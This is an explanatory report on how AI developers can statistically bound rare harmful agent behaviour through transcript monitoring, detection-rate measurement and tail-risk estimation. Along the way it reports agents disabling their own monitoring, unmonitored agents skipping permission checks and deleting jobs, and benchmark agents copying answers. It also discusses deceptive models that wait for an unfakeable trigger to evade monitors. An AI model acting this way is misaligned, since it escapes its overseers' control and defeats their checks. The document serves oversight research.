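Anthropic tested its second stage by placing five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic. The stage surfaced four of them. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 28% to 99%. Two real incidents also failed to reach researchers through the monitoring system, although the first stage flagged both. In each, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Anthropic thinks the incidents were missed because the second stage was focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company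 also regularly changes that stage's filters without measuring how many harmful cases the new ones discard.

Staged monitoring is also available as a product. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives the company's own figures for its monitor, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Fixed rules approve or deny 55% of actions in Apollo's internal traffic. A cheap model screens the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. Apollo reports that the standard version catches 92.9% of high-severity failures, including all those in the top two of its ten severity levels, and blocks none of the benign actions in its test. It adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. A cheaper version catches 88.4% of high-severity failures and adds 1–3% to the cost.

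Apollo measured detection on synthetic attacks, made by inserting failures into real coding sessions. The test set had 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. Apollo used its evaluations to choose the models and thresholds, so the product may do somewhat worse on new attacks.

The 92.9% can't directly replace the 70% in the base example, because it describes single actions and leaves out human review. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. Apollo says Watcher Live blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in ordinary use. At exactly one in 1,000, about 10% of sessions with 100 actions would have at least one blocked. Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. For long-running agents, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user would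 not approve. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

### Reading ten million sessions a month

If the company with ten million sessions reads them all, resolves every flag and confirms no harm, the basic sample-size formula gives the highest rate of harmful sessions that it can't exclude at 95% confidence:

P ≈ 3 / (10,000,000 × 0.7), or about one in 2.3 million

The random sample of 428,000 ruled out only rates above one in 100,000, so the full reading is about 23 times as informative. Both figures depend on the 70% being right.

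This result treats the month's sessions as a sample of how the agents behave under the same conditions, which is the right approach for predicting further sessions. The company can make a slightly stronger claim about the month itself. If three sessions had been harmful, it would have missed all of them with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so it can be more than 95% confident that fewer than three of the ten million sessions were harmful.

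Full coverage ensures that no harmful session is missed because it wasn't sampled, but the monitor can still fail to flag one. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the true detection probability.

| True detection probability | Highest rate not excluded by a clean month | Harmful sessions a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 2.3 million | 4 |
| 35% | 1 in 1.2 million | 9 |
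| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |

A company that monitors only a sample of sessions can make up for a weak monitor by reading more of them, but one that already reads every session has to improve the monitor. Running the same monitor again on the same sessions helps only if its misses are random.

Full coverage also means more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ten million sessions a month would produce about 100,000 flags, or some 3,300 a day, even if no session were harmful. Human review could be a bigger obstacle than computing power. An automated second stage can discard most of the flags, as Anthropic's does, but it will also discard some that are correct.

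### Sessions that the monitor never sees

Monitors rarely cover every session. Anthropic suggested in April that the gaps in its coverage probably acted like a fixed reduction in the monitor's detection rate. On that assumption, a company that monitors 94% of its sessions has an overall detection probability of about 66% and can exclude rates above one in 2.2 million. If it monitors 75%, the figures are 52.5% and one in 1.8 million, so neither gap weakens the conclusion much.

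The assumption fails if the unread sessions are riskier than the others. A company that reads 99% of its sessions will still miss half of the harmful ones if that half falls in the unread 1%. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that the companies report too little for outsiders to judge their monitors, and recommends that they publish the share of outputs monitored in each type of deployment. Those figures would help show whether the gaps in monitoring are in risky places, as they were when Anthropic read only a sample of its evaluations.

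Some sessions leave no transcript. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led the agent to start other agents that could skip permission checks. People discovered that the agents were running unmonitored when one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

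Unlogged sessions leave no transcripts to sample, so a company would have to look for them by sampling accounts. It could pick 300 accounts at random and compare their connections to its models with the monitoring records. If the records were complete for all 300, the company could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of accounts had unlogged sessions, assuming the check would have caught any in the sample.

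Coverage can also lapse after a company has set it up. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out their tasks. At Anthropic, one setting switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests on traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. A later review of the retained transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. False alarms can help reveal such lapses, because a monitor that normally raises 3,300 flags a day and suddenly raises none has probably stopped working.

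Privacy is another limit, because Anthropic has agreed not to keep any data from some customers. A monitor could still check these customers' sessions while they run, but nobody could reread them months later with a better monitor. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. According to the commentary, this may drive away customers in highly regulated industries.

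Developers have even less access to sessions on other organisations' computers. Since its July incidents, Anthropic has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to monitor those models continuously. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't impose monitoring on the people who run it and normally receives no transcripts from them.

A researcher studying a published model might persuade some of the firms that use it to share their transcripts. Reading every session from 50 firms would cover those firms fully but no others, so the researcher would have to think about sampling again, this time of firms. If a fault affected 5% of firms, a random sample of 59 would probably include an affected one, as with the 59 plants in the earlier example. A sample of 59 volunteers might not include one, because firms that watch their agents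 carefully may be more willing to share.

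## The case that observation cannot rule out very rare catastrophes

At 70% detection, finding no incidents in a month of ten million sessions excludes rates above about one in 2.3 million, which may be good enough for false police tips. Sceptics want to exclude far lower rates for the worst things an agent might do. Excluding a rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence requires finding no incidents in about 4.3 billion sessions, which would take some 36 years at ten million a month. If the true rate were one in a billion, the company should expect about four catastrophes in that time, so it would have to run the risk it wants to exclude in order to test the agent.

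A larger company with a billion sessions a month could rule out a catastrophe rate of one in a billion sessions in little more than four months, but at that volume, this rate would mean a catastrophe every month. If the limit is set per year instead of per session, the number of sessions doesn't affect how long the company must observe. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes happen less than once a decade, any company with 70% detection needs about 43 years without a detected catastrophe. A catastrophe would probably come to light without a monitor, but even perfect detection would only reduce this to 30 years.

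### Failure-free operation in software engineering

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs for jobs such as controlling an aircraft, where the standard might be a one in a billion chance of failure in ten hours. A program that just met this standard would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

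Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program, plotted how the failure rate fell with each fix, and extended the line. The program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

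Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record is worth by itself. Suppose failures happen at a constant rate λ, and an observer initially treats every value of λ as equally likely. A clean period of length t₀ has probability e^(−λt₀), so the observer's belief about λ afterwards has density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further period t over that belief gives

chance of no failure in a further period t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

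When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, there is an even chance that the next thousand will also be clean, and it would take a billion clean hours to give the same odds for the next billion.

For agents, missed cases weaken the evidence from clean sessions. If a monitor detects a fraction S of harmful sessions and has found none in n sessions, the chance that the next m include no harmful one is Sn/(Sn + m). At 70% detection, a company that finds no harm in one month's ten million sessions has only a 41% chance that the next month's ten million will all be harmless. After a clean year at the same volume, the chance for the next month is 89%.

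Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can feed it ten a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.32 years. They thought most real-time systems could not be sped up this way, but some agents might be. Suppose a company uses an agent for 1,000 sensitive jobs a month and can simulate ten million a month. One catastrophe a decade would be one in 120,000 jobs. About 514,000 simulated jobs without a catastrophe would exclude that rate, and the company could run them in less than two days. For rarely used agents, this is a good answer to the sceptics, provided that the simulation includes whatever would trigger the catastrophe and that the agent does not behave better when it recognises a simulation.

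Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards also produces very low figures, at least on paper. If an agent attempts something catastrophic in one session out of 100,000, the sandbox fails to contain one attempt in 100, and a real-time check misses one in ten, then an attempt gets past both in one session out of 100 million, provided the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same reasoning for programs that separate teams write to one specification and that then vote on each answer. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and did so independently, a majority would fail about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson gave 27 such versions a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testers also cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates. Versions that fail together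 once in ten million hours would most likely show no joint failure in a century of tests. Independence is especially doubtful for agents, because whatever gets an agent out of its sandbox may also get it past the check.

### When one event is too many

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in September 2024, defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it "must never occur in the real world". Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not. On this definition, any design prevalence above zero is too high, because it is a rate of catastrophes that the surveyors accept they might miss. With a design prevalence of zero, the formula would require infinitely many sessions.

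A surveillance statistician can reply that a survey is only meant to bound a rate. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes a similar point about software, saying that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. Demanding a rate of zero would also count against every branch of engineering, because none achieves it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the usual aviation requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which they do not consider unreasonable.

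The reply is correct about what surveys claim, but it doesn't close the gap between what monitoring can show and what safety requires. After a month with no observed catastrophes, the rate could still be as high as four a month, and nobody would accept that as a safety limit, however honestly the company worded it.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers therefore had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for agents would be to withhold any access that would let a single session do catastrophic damage. This seems the most practical conclusion to draw from the 1993 papers, although it rules out some of the uses people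 want agents for.

### Triggers that past sessions did not contain

An engineer can test a bridge by loading it with more weight than it will ever carry in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of stress. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that works reliably for one user may fail often for another. If an agent behaves well until it receives a certain combination of instructions, and nobody has yet given it that combination, then 4.3 billion clean sessions provide no evidence about what it will do when someone does.

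The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can do harm later. The Alignment Research Center suggests that such a model might wait to do harm until it sees something that testers can't fake, like the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Neither more sampling nor a better monitor would help rule this out.

The statistician can again narrow the claim, this time to the conditions that occurred in the sessions examined. The claim stays true, but it doesn't cover conditions nobody has seen, which is where a catastrophe is most worrying. Researchers are trying to go beyond the observed conditions in two ways, by looking inside the model and by measuring how close it has come to misbehaving.

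### Estimating the probability from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one. Let M(x) be what a model does with an input x, let D be the distribution that the inputs come from, and let C be a catastrophe detector that returns 1 for catastrophic actions. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

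even when billions of samples would contain no case. Suppose that a catastrophe required 20 features of the model's internal activity to be active at once, and that each was independently active on one input in 100. The probability would be (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), and a researcher could work this out without ever seeing all 20 together.

The centre's first methods follow the inputs through the network. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. The simplest method describes the activations at one layer with a many-dimensional bell curve, then calculates the best-fitting bell curve for the next layer, and so on until the final layer, which gives the detector's verdict. Another method describes the activations as a sum of independent features.

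The centre itself called this approach fundamentally flawed, partly because each step discards information about how the network computed its numbers. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, compute the same property again in the next layer, and check whether the two answers match. They always match, but the method treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

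Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first tests on language models, using very small ones with one, two and four layers. They studied a harmless rare event, in which the model's top choice for the next token, or word fragment, was a particular one. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

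Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. If it draws an input 1,000 times as often as it naturally occurs, each hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other two methods used the model's internal activity or output scores. The better of these split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across samples, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling did best, and the recombination method also beat ordinary sampling. This ranking was awkward for the larger project because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the bad output, and it fails when it cannot find them.

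Work in 2026 has made the ranking less clear. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated. Their own method works in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, as a safety team might want, the recombination method scored best because it overestimates.

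In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the centre's own researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) replace sampling with methods that track averages, covariances and higher-order statistics from layer to layer. On simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, these methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is what the sceptics' problem requires. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights and random inputs.

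An agent with tools is very different from what either test covered. The catastrophe detector still has to recognise a catastrophe, and the Alignment Research Center does not know how to build one that does so dependably. The input distribution still has to give the trigger some probability. Developers could widen it by adding noise to ordinary inputs, but they would still miss a specific future event that they had failed to imagine. The centre hopes that a rough estimate might be enough to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one, because it expects a deceptive model to mistake a test for a real opportunity now and then, which would make its probability of catastrophe much higher.

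### Extrapolating from small samples to deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) still rely on sampling, but they learn more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query once. A thousand queries may all get harmless answers even though their elicitation probabilities differ enormously. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the researchers found that these highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

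Let p be a query's elicitation probability, and give the query a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores thin out in a regular way. If one query in n scores above ψ, then for large n

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation and extend the line to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 is above 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in n. One query in 10,000 would then be above 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 1.7%. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem after testing only 1,000 queries, even if none appeared in the test.

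Jones and colleagues first tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

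In a second test, closer to agent behaviour, the researchers gave a model many different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast how often the instructions would make it choose the misaligned answer, using only evaluations in which it had never done so. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

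An error of a factor of ten or 50 is tolerable in an early warning but much less so in a claim of safety, and the company would not know whether the forecast was too high or too low. The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, whereas going from 1,000 sessions to a billion requires six. And the method assumes that evaluation and deployment involve the same kinds of query, so it offers no protection against a new trigger.

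Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, have since measured elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so that about 500 are enough to detect a probability of around one in 10,000. They alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample from that version, and use importance sampling to correct for the difference. They also found that extrapolation to unseen queries still works with these estimates.

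Some of their findings support the sceptics, though. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One harmless session is therefore weak evidence of safety, even in the same situation. Measuring an agent's probability of harmful behaviour properly would mean rerunning whole sessions, with every file and website restored to its earlier state.

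### Adding prior evidence to a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini accept that their even-odds result assumes an unrealistic prior, because engineers rarely start from ignorance. But they show that even with a better prior, a test adds almost nothing when the target is far longer than the test. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and someone wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. In their example, that person must have believed before the test that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

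Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that expert judgement will always play a part, because people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. Conservative Bayesian methods ask experts for only a small part of a prior and fill in the rest with the most pessimistic values. Suppose an expert has a confidence θ that an agent will never do a certain thing, and no opinion about the rate q if it might. After n clean sessions, the chance that the next one is harmful is

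(1 − θ) × q × (1 − Sq)^n / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sq)^n]

The method uses whichever q makes this largest. A high q would make the clean record unlikely, and a tiny q hardly matters, so the worst case lies in between, near 1/(Sn). The table gives the results for ten million clean sessions with 70% detection.

| Prior confidence that the agent never does it | Worst-case chance that the next session is harmful |
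|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 25 million |
| 90% | 1 in 178 million |
| 99% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

In the last row, one clean month appears to do better than the 36 years of observation, but most of that comes from the 99%, which needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered justifying such a figure by a developer's past successes. If an observer starts from ignorance and a method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten earlier models without the behaviour would justify 92%, and it would take 98 to justify 99%. The developer would also have to know that the new model resembled the earlier ones, and that each of those was free of the behaviour, which is the original problem.

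Saying "never" about a language model is also a strong claim, given how many requests eventually got a harmful answer from Angell and colleagues' models. If the expert were instead 90% confident that the rate is below one in ten billion, the second row would barely change.

Even so, the method improves on informal judgement because a critic can see which belief the conclusion depends on. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis that Littlewood co-supervised, acknowledges that some results of this kind are very conservative, but suggests that they can serve as a warning against bolder claims based on looser reasoning. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is more optimistic than the 1993 papers and argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For an agent,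 the prior would be easiest to defend where it rests on something other than past behaviour, such as a sandbox with no outside connection.

### Minor incidents as precursors

Catastrophes may be related to milder and more common incidents. An agent that will one day do great damage might first get round small restrictions, and a company can count those cases without waiting decades.

Suppose that, in ten million sessions, an agent gets round a restriction in 10,000 and goes on to enter an outside system in 100 of those. None of the 100 ends in catastrophe. Assume perfect detection, for simplicity. By the rule of three, the company can say that fewer than about 3% of such break-ins end in catastrophe. Multiplying the steps gives

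(1/1,000) × (1/100) × (3/100) = 3 in 10 million

The company would have reached the same bound by ignoring the precursors and noting that ten million sessions contained no catastrophe. A company can learn what to fix by counting minor incidents, but the count does not by itself tighten the bound.

To gain anything, the company needs more evidence about the last step. It could restart each of the 100 sessions 1,000 times from just after the break-in, inside a sealed copy of the environment. If all 100,000 continuations were harmless, the last factor would fall to 3 in 100,000 and the whole product to 3 in ten billion. This is Parulekar and Liu's staged method, applied to sessions instead of activations. OpenAI has already replayed some earlier situations to test new safeguards.

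The calculation is sound if catastrophe depends on chance variation in what the agent does next. If it depends on the situation, the company has still examined only 100 situations, however often it reruns them, and the limit stays at 3 in ten million. Elicitation probabilities could help show which is true. If a few of the 100 sessions came much closer to catastrophe than the rest, the company should expect some future sessions to come closer still. Jones and colleagues propose similarly tracking the highest elicitation probability so far in deployed models, to measure how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour.

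Precursors are most informative about catastrophes that an agent would cause by mistake, because mistakes range from minor to severe. A deceptive model waiting to commit a large offence would have strong reason to avoid small ones, so its record might look better than an honest model's.

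## Can a monitor's detection probability be measured?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a company detects 70% of the harmful sessions it examines, but nobody measured that figure. A company needs to know its detection probability to choose a sample size if it samples sessions, or to interpret a month with no detections if it reads them all. Sceptics doubt that anyone can measure this probability for the harms that matter most, because nobody has a list of the cases a monitor missed. This is the first point on which the three views disagree.

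Pest surveyors have the same difficulty. Their usual answer is to hide some targets and see how many the searchers find.

### Seeded trials, repeat surveys and search-time curves

In a seeded trial, an experimenter plants a known number of targets, sends out searchers who don't know the locations, and estimates the detection probability by dividing the number found by the number planted. Hauser, Garrard and Moore, in *Estimating detection rates and probabilities*, consider estimates from such experiments more reliable than those made during routine surveys. They also say that many published studies take the detection probability from expert opinion or use a value chosen only for illustration.

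In one of their own trials, the researchers placed 70 potted orange hawkweeds, an invasive weed, in 34 groups across two hectares of the Australian alps. Twelve people each searched for about an hour and a half, carrying GPS receivers that showed which plants they had come near. Individual searchers detected between 9% and 100% of the groups they came near. Groups of three or five plants had about three times the detection rate of single plants.

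Detection also depends on how long people look. Suppose a searcher has the same small chance of finding the target in every instant, at an average rate of b per minute. Over a very short time Δt, the chance of missing it is 1 − bΔt. Multiplying these chances over t minutes gives e^(−bt), so the detection probability is

S(t) = 1 − e^(−bt)

and the average time to find the target is 1/b. Researchers estimate b by timing searchers.

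Hauser and colleagues fitted this curve to surveys of 16 grassland plots, in which observers spent 90 minutes noting when they first saw each plant species. One species was serrated tussock, a weed that resembles some native grasses. In good conditions, an experienced observer took an average of 33 minutes to find it, which gives an 84% chance of finding it within an hour. Less experienced observers averaged 53 minutes, which gives a 68% chance.

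Nobody had planted the tussock. The researchers relied on repeat surveys, in which several people search the same place and each person's finds reveal what the others missed. Where at least one observer found the weed, 35% of the surveys had missed it. The difficulty is a plot where nobody finds anything, which could be empty or could have defeated everyone. If the weed is present with probability ψ, and each survey of an infested plot finds it with probability d, then

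chance that X surveys all find nothing = (1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − d)^X

The plots with mixed results help to separate ψ from d, provided that the surveys miss the weed independently.

For a monitor, search time could mean the computation it uses on a transcript or the number of times it reads it. A company could measure detection at several levels of effort and see whether more reading is worth the extra computation. But the curve 1 − e^(−bt) always approaches 100% as t grows, so it would be wrong if the monitor can't recognise some cases however long it reads.

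### A field experiment near the port of Auckland

Bulman, Kimberley and Gadgil (1999), in *Estimation of the Efficiency of Pest Detection Surveys*, tested the independence assumption directly. They put imitation pest damage in three parks near the port of Auckland: red paint on leaves, tape on branches, and, as insect colonies, small tags tucked under the bark of dead or dying trees and stumps. Five trained forest health advisers each searched all three parks twice. The table compares the share of the damage they found in a single round with the share expected if their misses had been independent.

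| Observers | Damage found | Expected with independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 66% | 74% |
| 3 | 76% | 87% |
| 4 | 82% | 93% |
| 5 | 87% | 97% |

Five observers did about as well as three would have if their misses had been independent. One person searching twice found 65% of the targets, almost the same as two different people. This suggests that the shared misses depended more on the targets than on the observers' habits. A single search found 70% of the painted leaves but less than 40% of the tape or tags.

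Detection increased with search time roughly as the curve predicts. In another of their trials, observers in a vehicle looked for damage along forest roads and found 32% of it at 45 km/h, 46% at 30 km/h and 77% at 15 km/h. Fitting 1 − e^(−bt) to the 45 km/h result predicts 44% at 30 km/h and 69% at 15 km/h.

Wardlaw, Bashford and colleagues (2008), in *Effectiveness of Routine Forest Health Surveillance in Detecting Pest and Disease Damage*, tried something closer to reading every transcript. They fixed imitation borer holes, cankers and bleeding sap to trees in Tasmanian eucalypt plantations, then had people spend about 20 seconds inspecting each tree in a marked plot. The inspectors found an average of 55% of this inconspicuous damage, and nearly 90% in the plantation where the trees were easiest to reach. For dead treetops, however, helicopter crews did better on average than people inspecting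 every tree from the ground, and spotted them even when only one tree in 1,000 had one.

A detection probability therefore applies to a particular method and kind of damage, and it can change from one year to the next. *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies* (Moore, McCarthy and colleagues, 2014) used 14 observers' searches of planted plots in a Melbourne park to predict how quickly observers would find two species the following year. The prediction was close for one species. For the other, the predicted rate was 0.55 finds a minute and the actual rate was 0.32, probably in part because the second year's plants were smaller. If the rate is constant throughout a search, that difference would cut the chance of finding a plant within five minutes from 94% to 80%.

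### Testing AI scanners against human reviewers

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can use agent transcripts to find flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests of what agents can do. Monitoring for harmful actions has the same form, because a scanner reads each transcript, people check its verdicts, and genuine cases can be rare.

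The researchers chose four kinds of flaw: the agent has access to the answer, a necessary tool is broken, the agent can pass by guessing, or the instructions don't specify the answer's format. They prompted GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score transcripts for each flaw from 0 to 3 and counted 2 or more as a flag. After finalising the prompts, they tested these scanners on held-out transcripts, which human reviewers scored on the same scale.

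Because a random sample would have contained few genuine flaws, the researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They then weighted the results to represent the whole test set. The table shows the share of flaws each scanner caught, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Flaw | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 70% (58–84) | 42% (33–53) | 75% (63–88) |
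| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51) | 45% (27–70) | 61% (40–89) |
| Passing by guessing | 19 | 93% (80–100) | 44% (29–64) | 93% (79–100) |
| Broken tool | 10 | 74% (42–100) | 17% (0–46) | 78% (45–100) |

The weighting lowers GPT-5.4's estimated detection rate for unclear answer format from 70% to 25%. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, but the reviewers had read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so each missed case had to stand for about seven times as many transcripts as each caught one. A company that checks mainly what its monitor flags would also overestimate its detection probability if it skipped this correction.

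Even the corrected figures may be too high. The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts on the test transcripts, which may have influenced their own. Mohl and colleagues also acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed some flaws. The calculation omits any flaw that both the scanner and the reviewer missed.

Results varied widely between benchmarks, but the reviewers read too few transcripts from each to give reliable rates. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, the scanners correctly found that agents could often read the answer in a graph's code without running the analysis. In SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software bugs, the scanners detected agents copying the official fix from the project's history. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, reviewers confirmed only a possible ambiguity about the answer format.

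The scanners did worse when they misinterpreted the task. In CVE-Bench, agents attack vulnerable websites. The scanners flagged almost every transcript from it for access to the answer, probably because the task involves looking for hidden information. In Tau2, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 misclassified the simulated customer's replies as leaked answers, while Sonnet 4.6 interpreted them correctly. The transcripts used to develop the scanners included no such conversations.

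Using both scanners improved detection. Together they caught 75% of the cases of access to the answer, though they would have caught 83% if their misses had been unrelated. For the other flaws, the combined figures are close to what unrelated misses would give, but the intervals are too wide to conclude much. Two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other more than the two different models did, so a second reading by a different model is probably more useful than a repeat by the same one.

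### How many transcripts, and how many confirmed cases

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% contain a flaw. They assumed that people catch 80% of flaws and scanners 50%, with people checking every flag. The basic sample-size formula gives

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 74 transcripts for human reviewers

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 119 transcripts for scanners

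which they round to 75 and 120. Some other figures in their appendix appear to be wrong.

| Flaw rate to exclude | Detection probability | Transcripts needed | Figure in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 119 | 119 |
| 5% | 100% | 59 | 59 |
| 2.5% | 50% | 239 | 199 |
| 2.5% | 100% | 119 | 99 |

The figures 199 and 99 are correct for a flaw rate of 3%, so the researchers may have read them off the wrong line of a graph. At a flaw rate of 2.5%, these figures give 92% confidence instead of 95%.

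A more serious problem is that the 50% detection probability assumed for scanners, which Mohl and colleagues call conservative, was too high for five of the eight combinations of scanner and flaw. Sonnet 4.6 had a detection probability of 17% for broken tools. With that probability, 120 clean transcripts give only 64% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 351.

Measuring the detection probability itself is much harder, because only transcripts with a genuine case contribute to the estimate. With m confirmed cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

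1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/m)

A hundred cases give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if S is 50%, and 7 if it is 85%, so Mohl and colleagues aimed for about that many. Although they concentrated on flagged transcripts, they found at most 62 cases of any one flaw. (They quote a margin of 8.5 points for an S of 85%, but that is the margin for 75%.)

To find 100 cases, reviewers must read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% have a flaw, but ten million if one session in 100,000 is harmful. Reviewing mainly flagged sessions doesn't solve this, because the monitor's misses are among the unflagged ones. Suppose a monitor flags 100,000 of ten million sessions and misses 30 harmful ones among the remaining 9.9 million. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 990,000 unflagged transcripts without a mistake and find no harmful ones before they could say with 95% confidence that no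 more than 30 remained. For rare harms, a company therefore has little choice but to plant harmful test cases.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies plant synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. GovAI knows of no other developer that has published information about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring, and it finds gaps in what both companies report.

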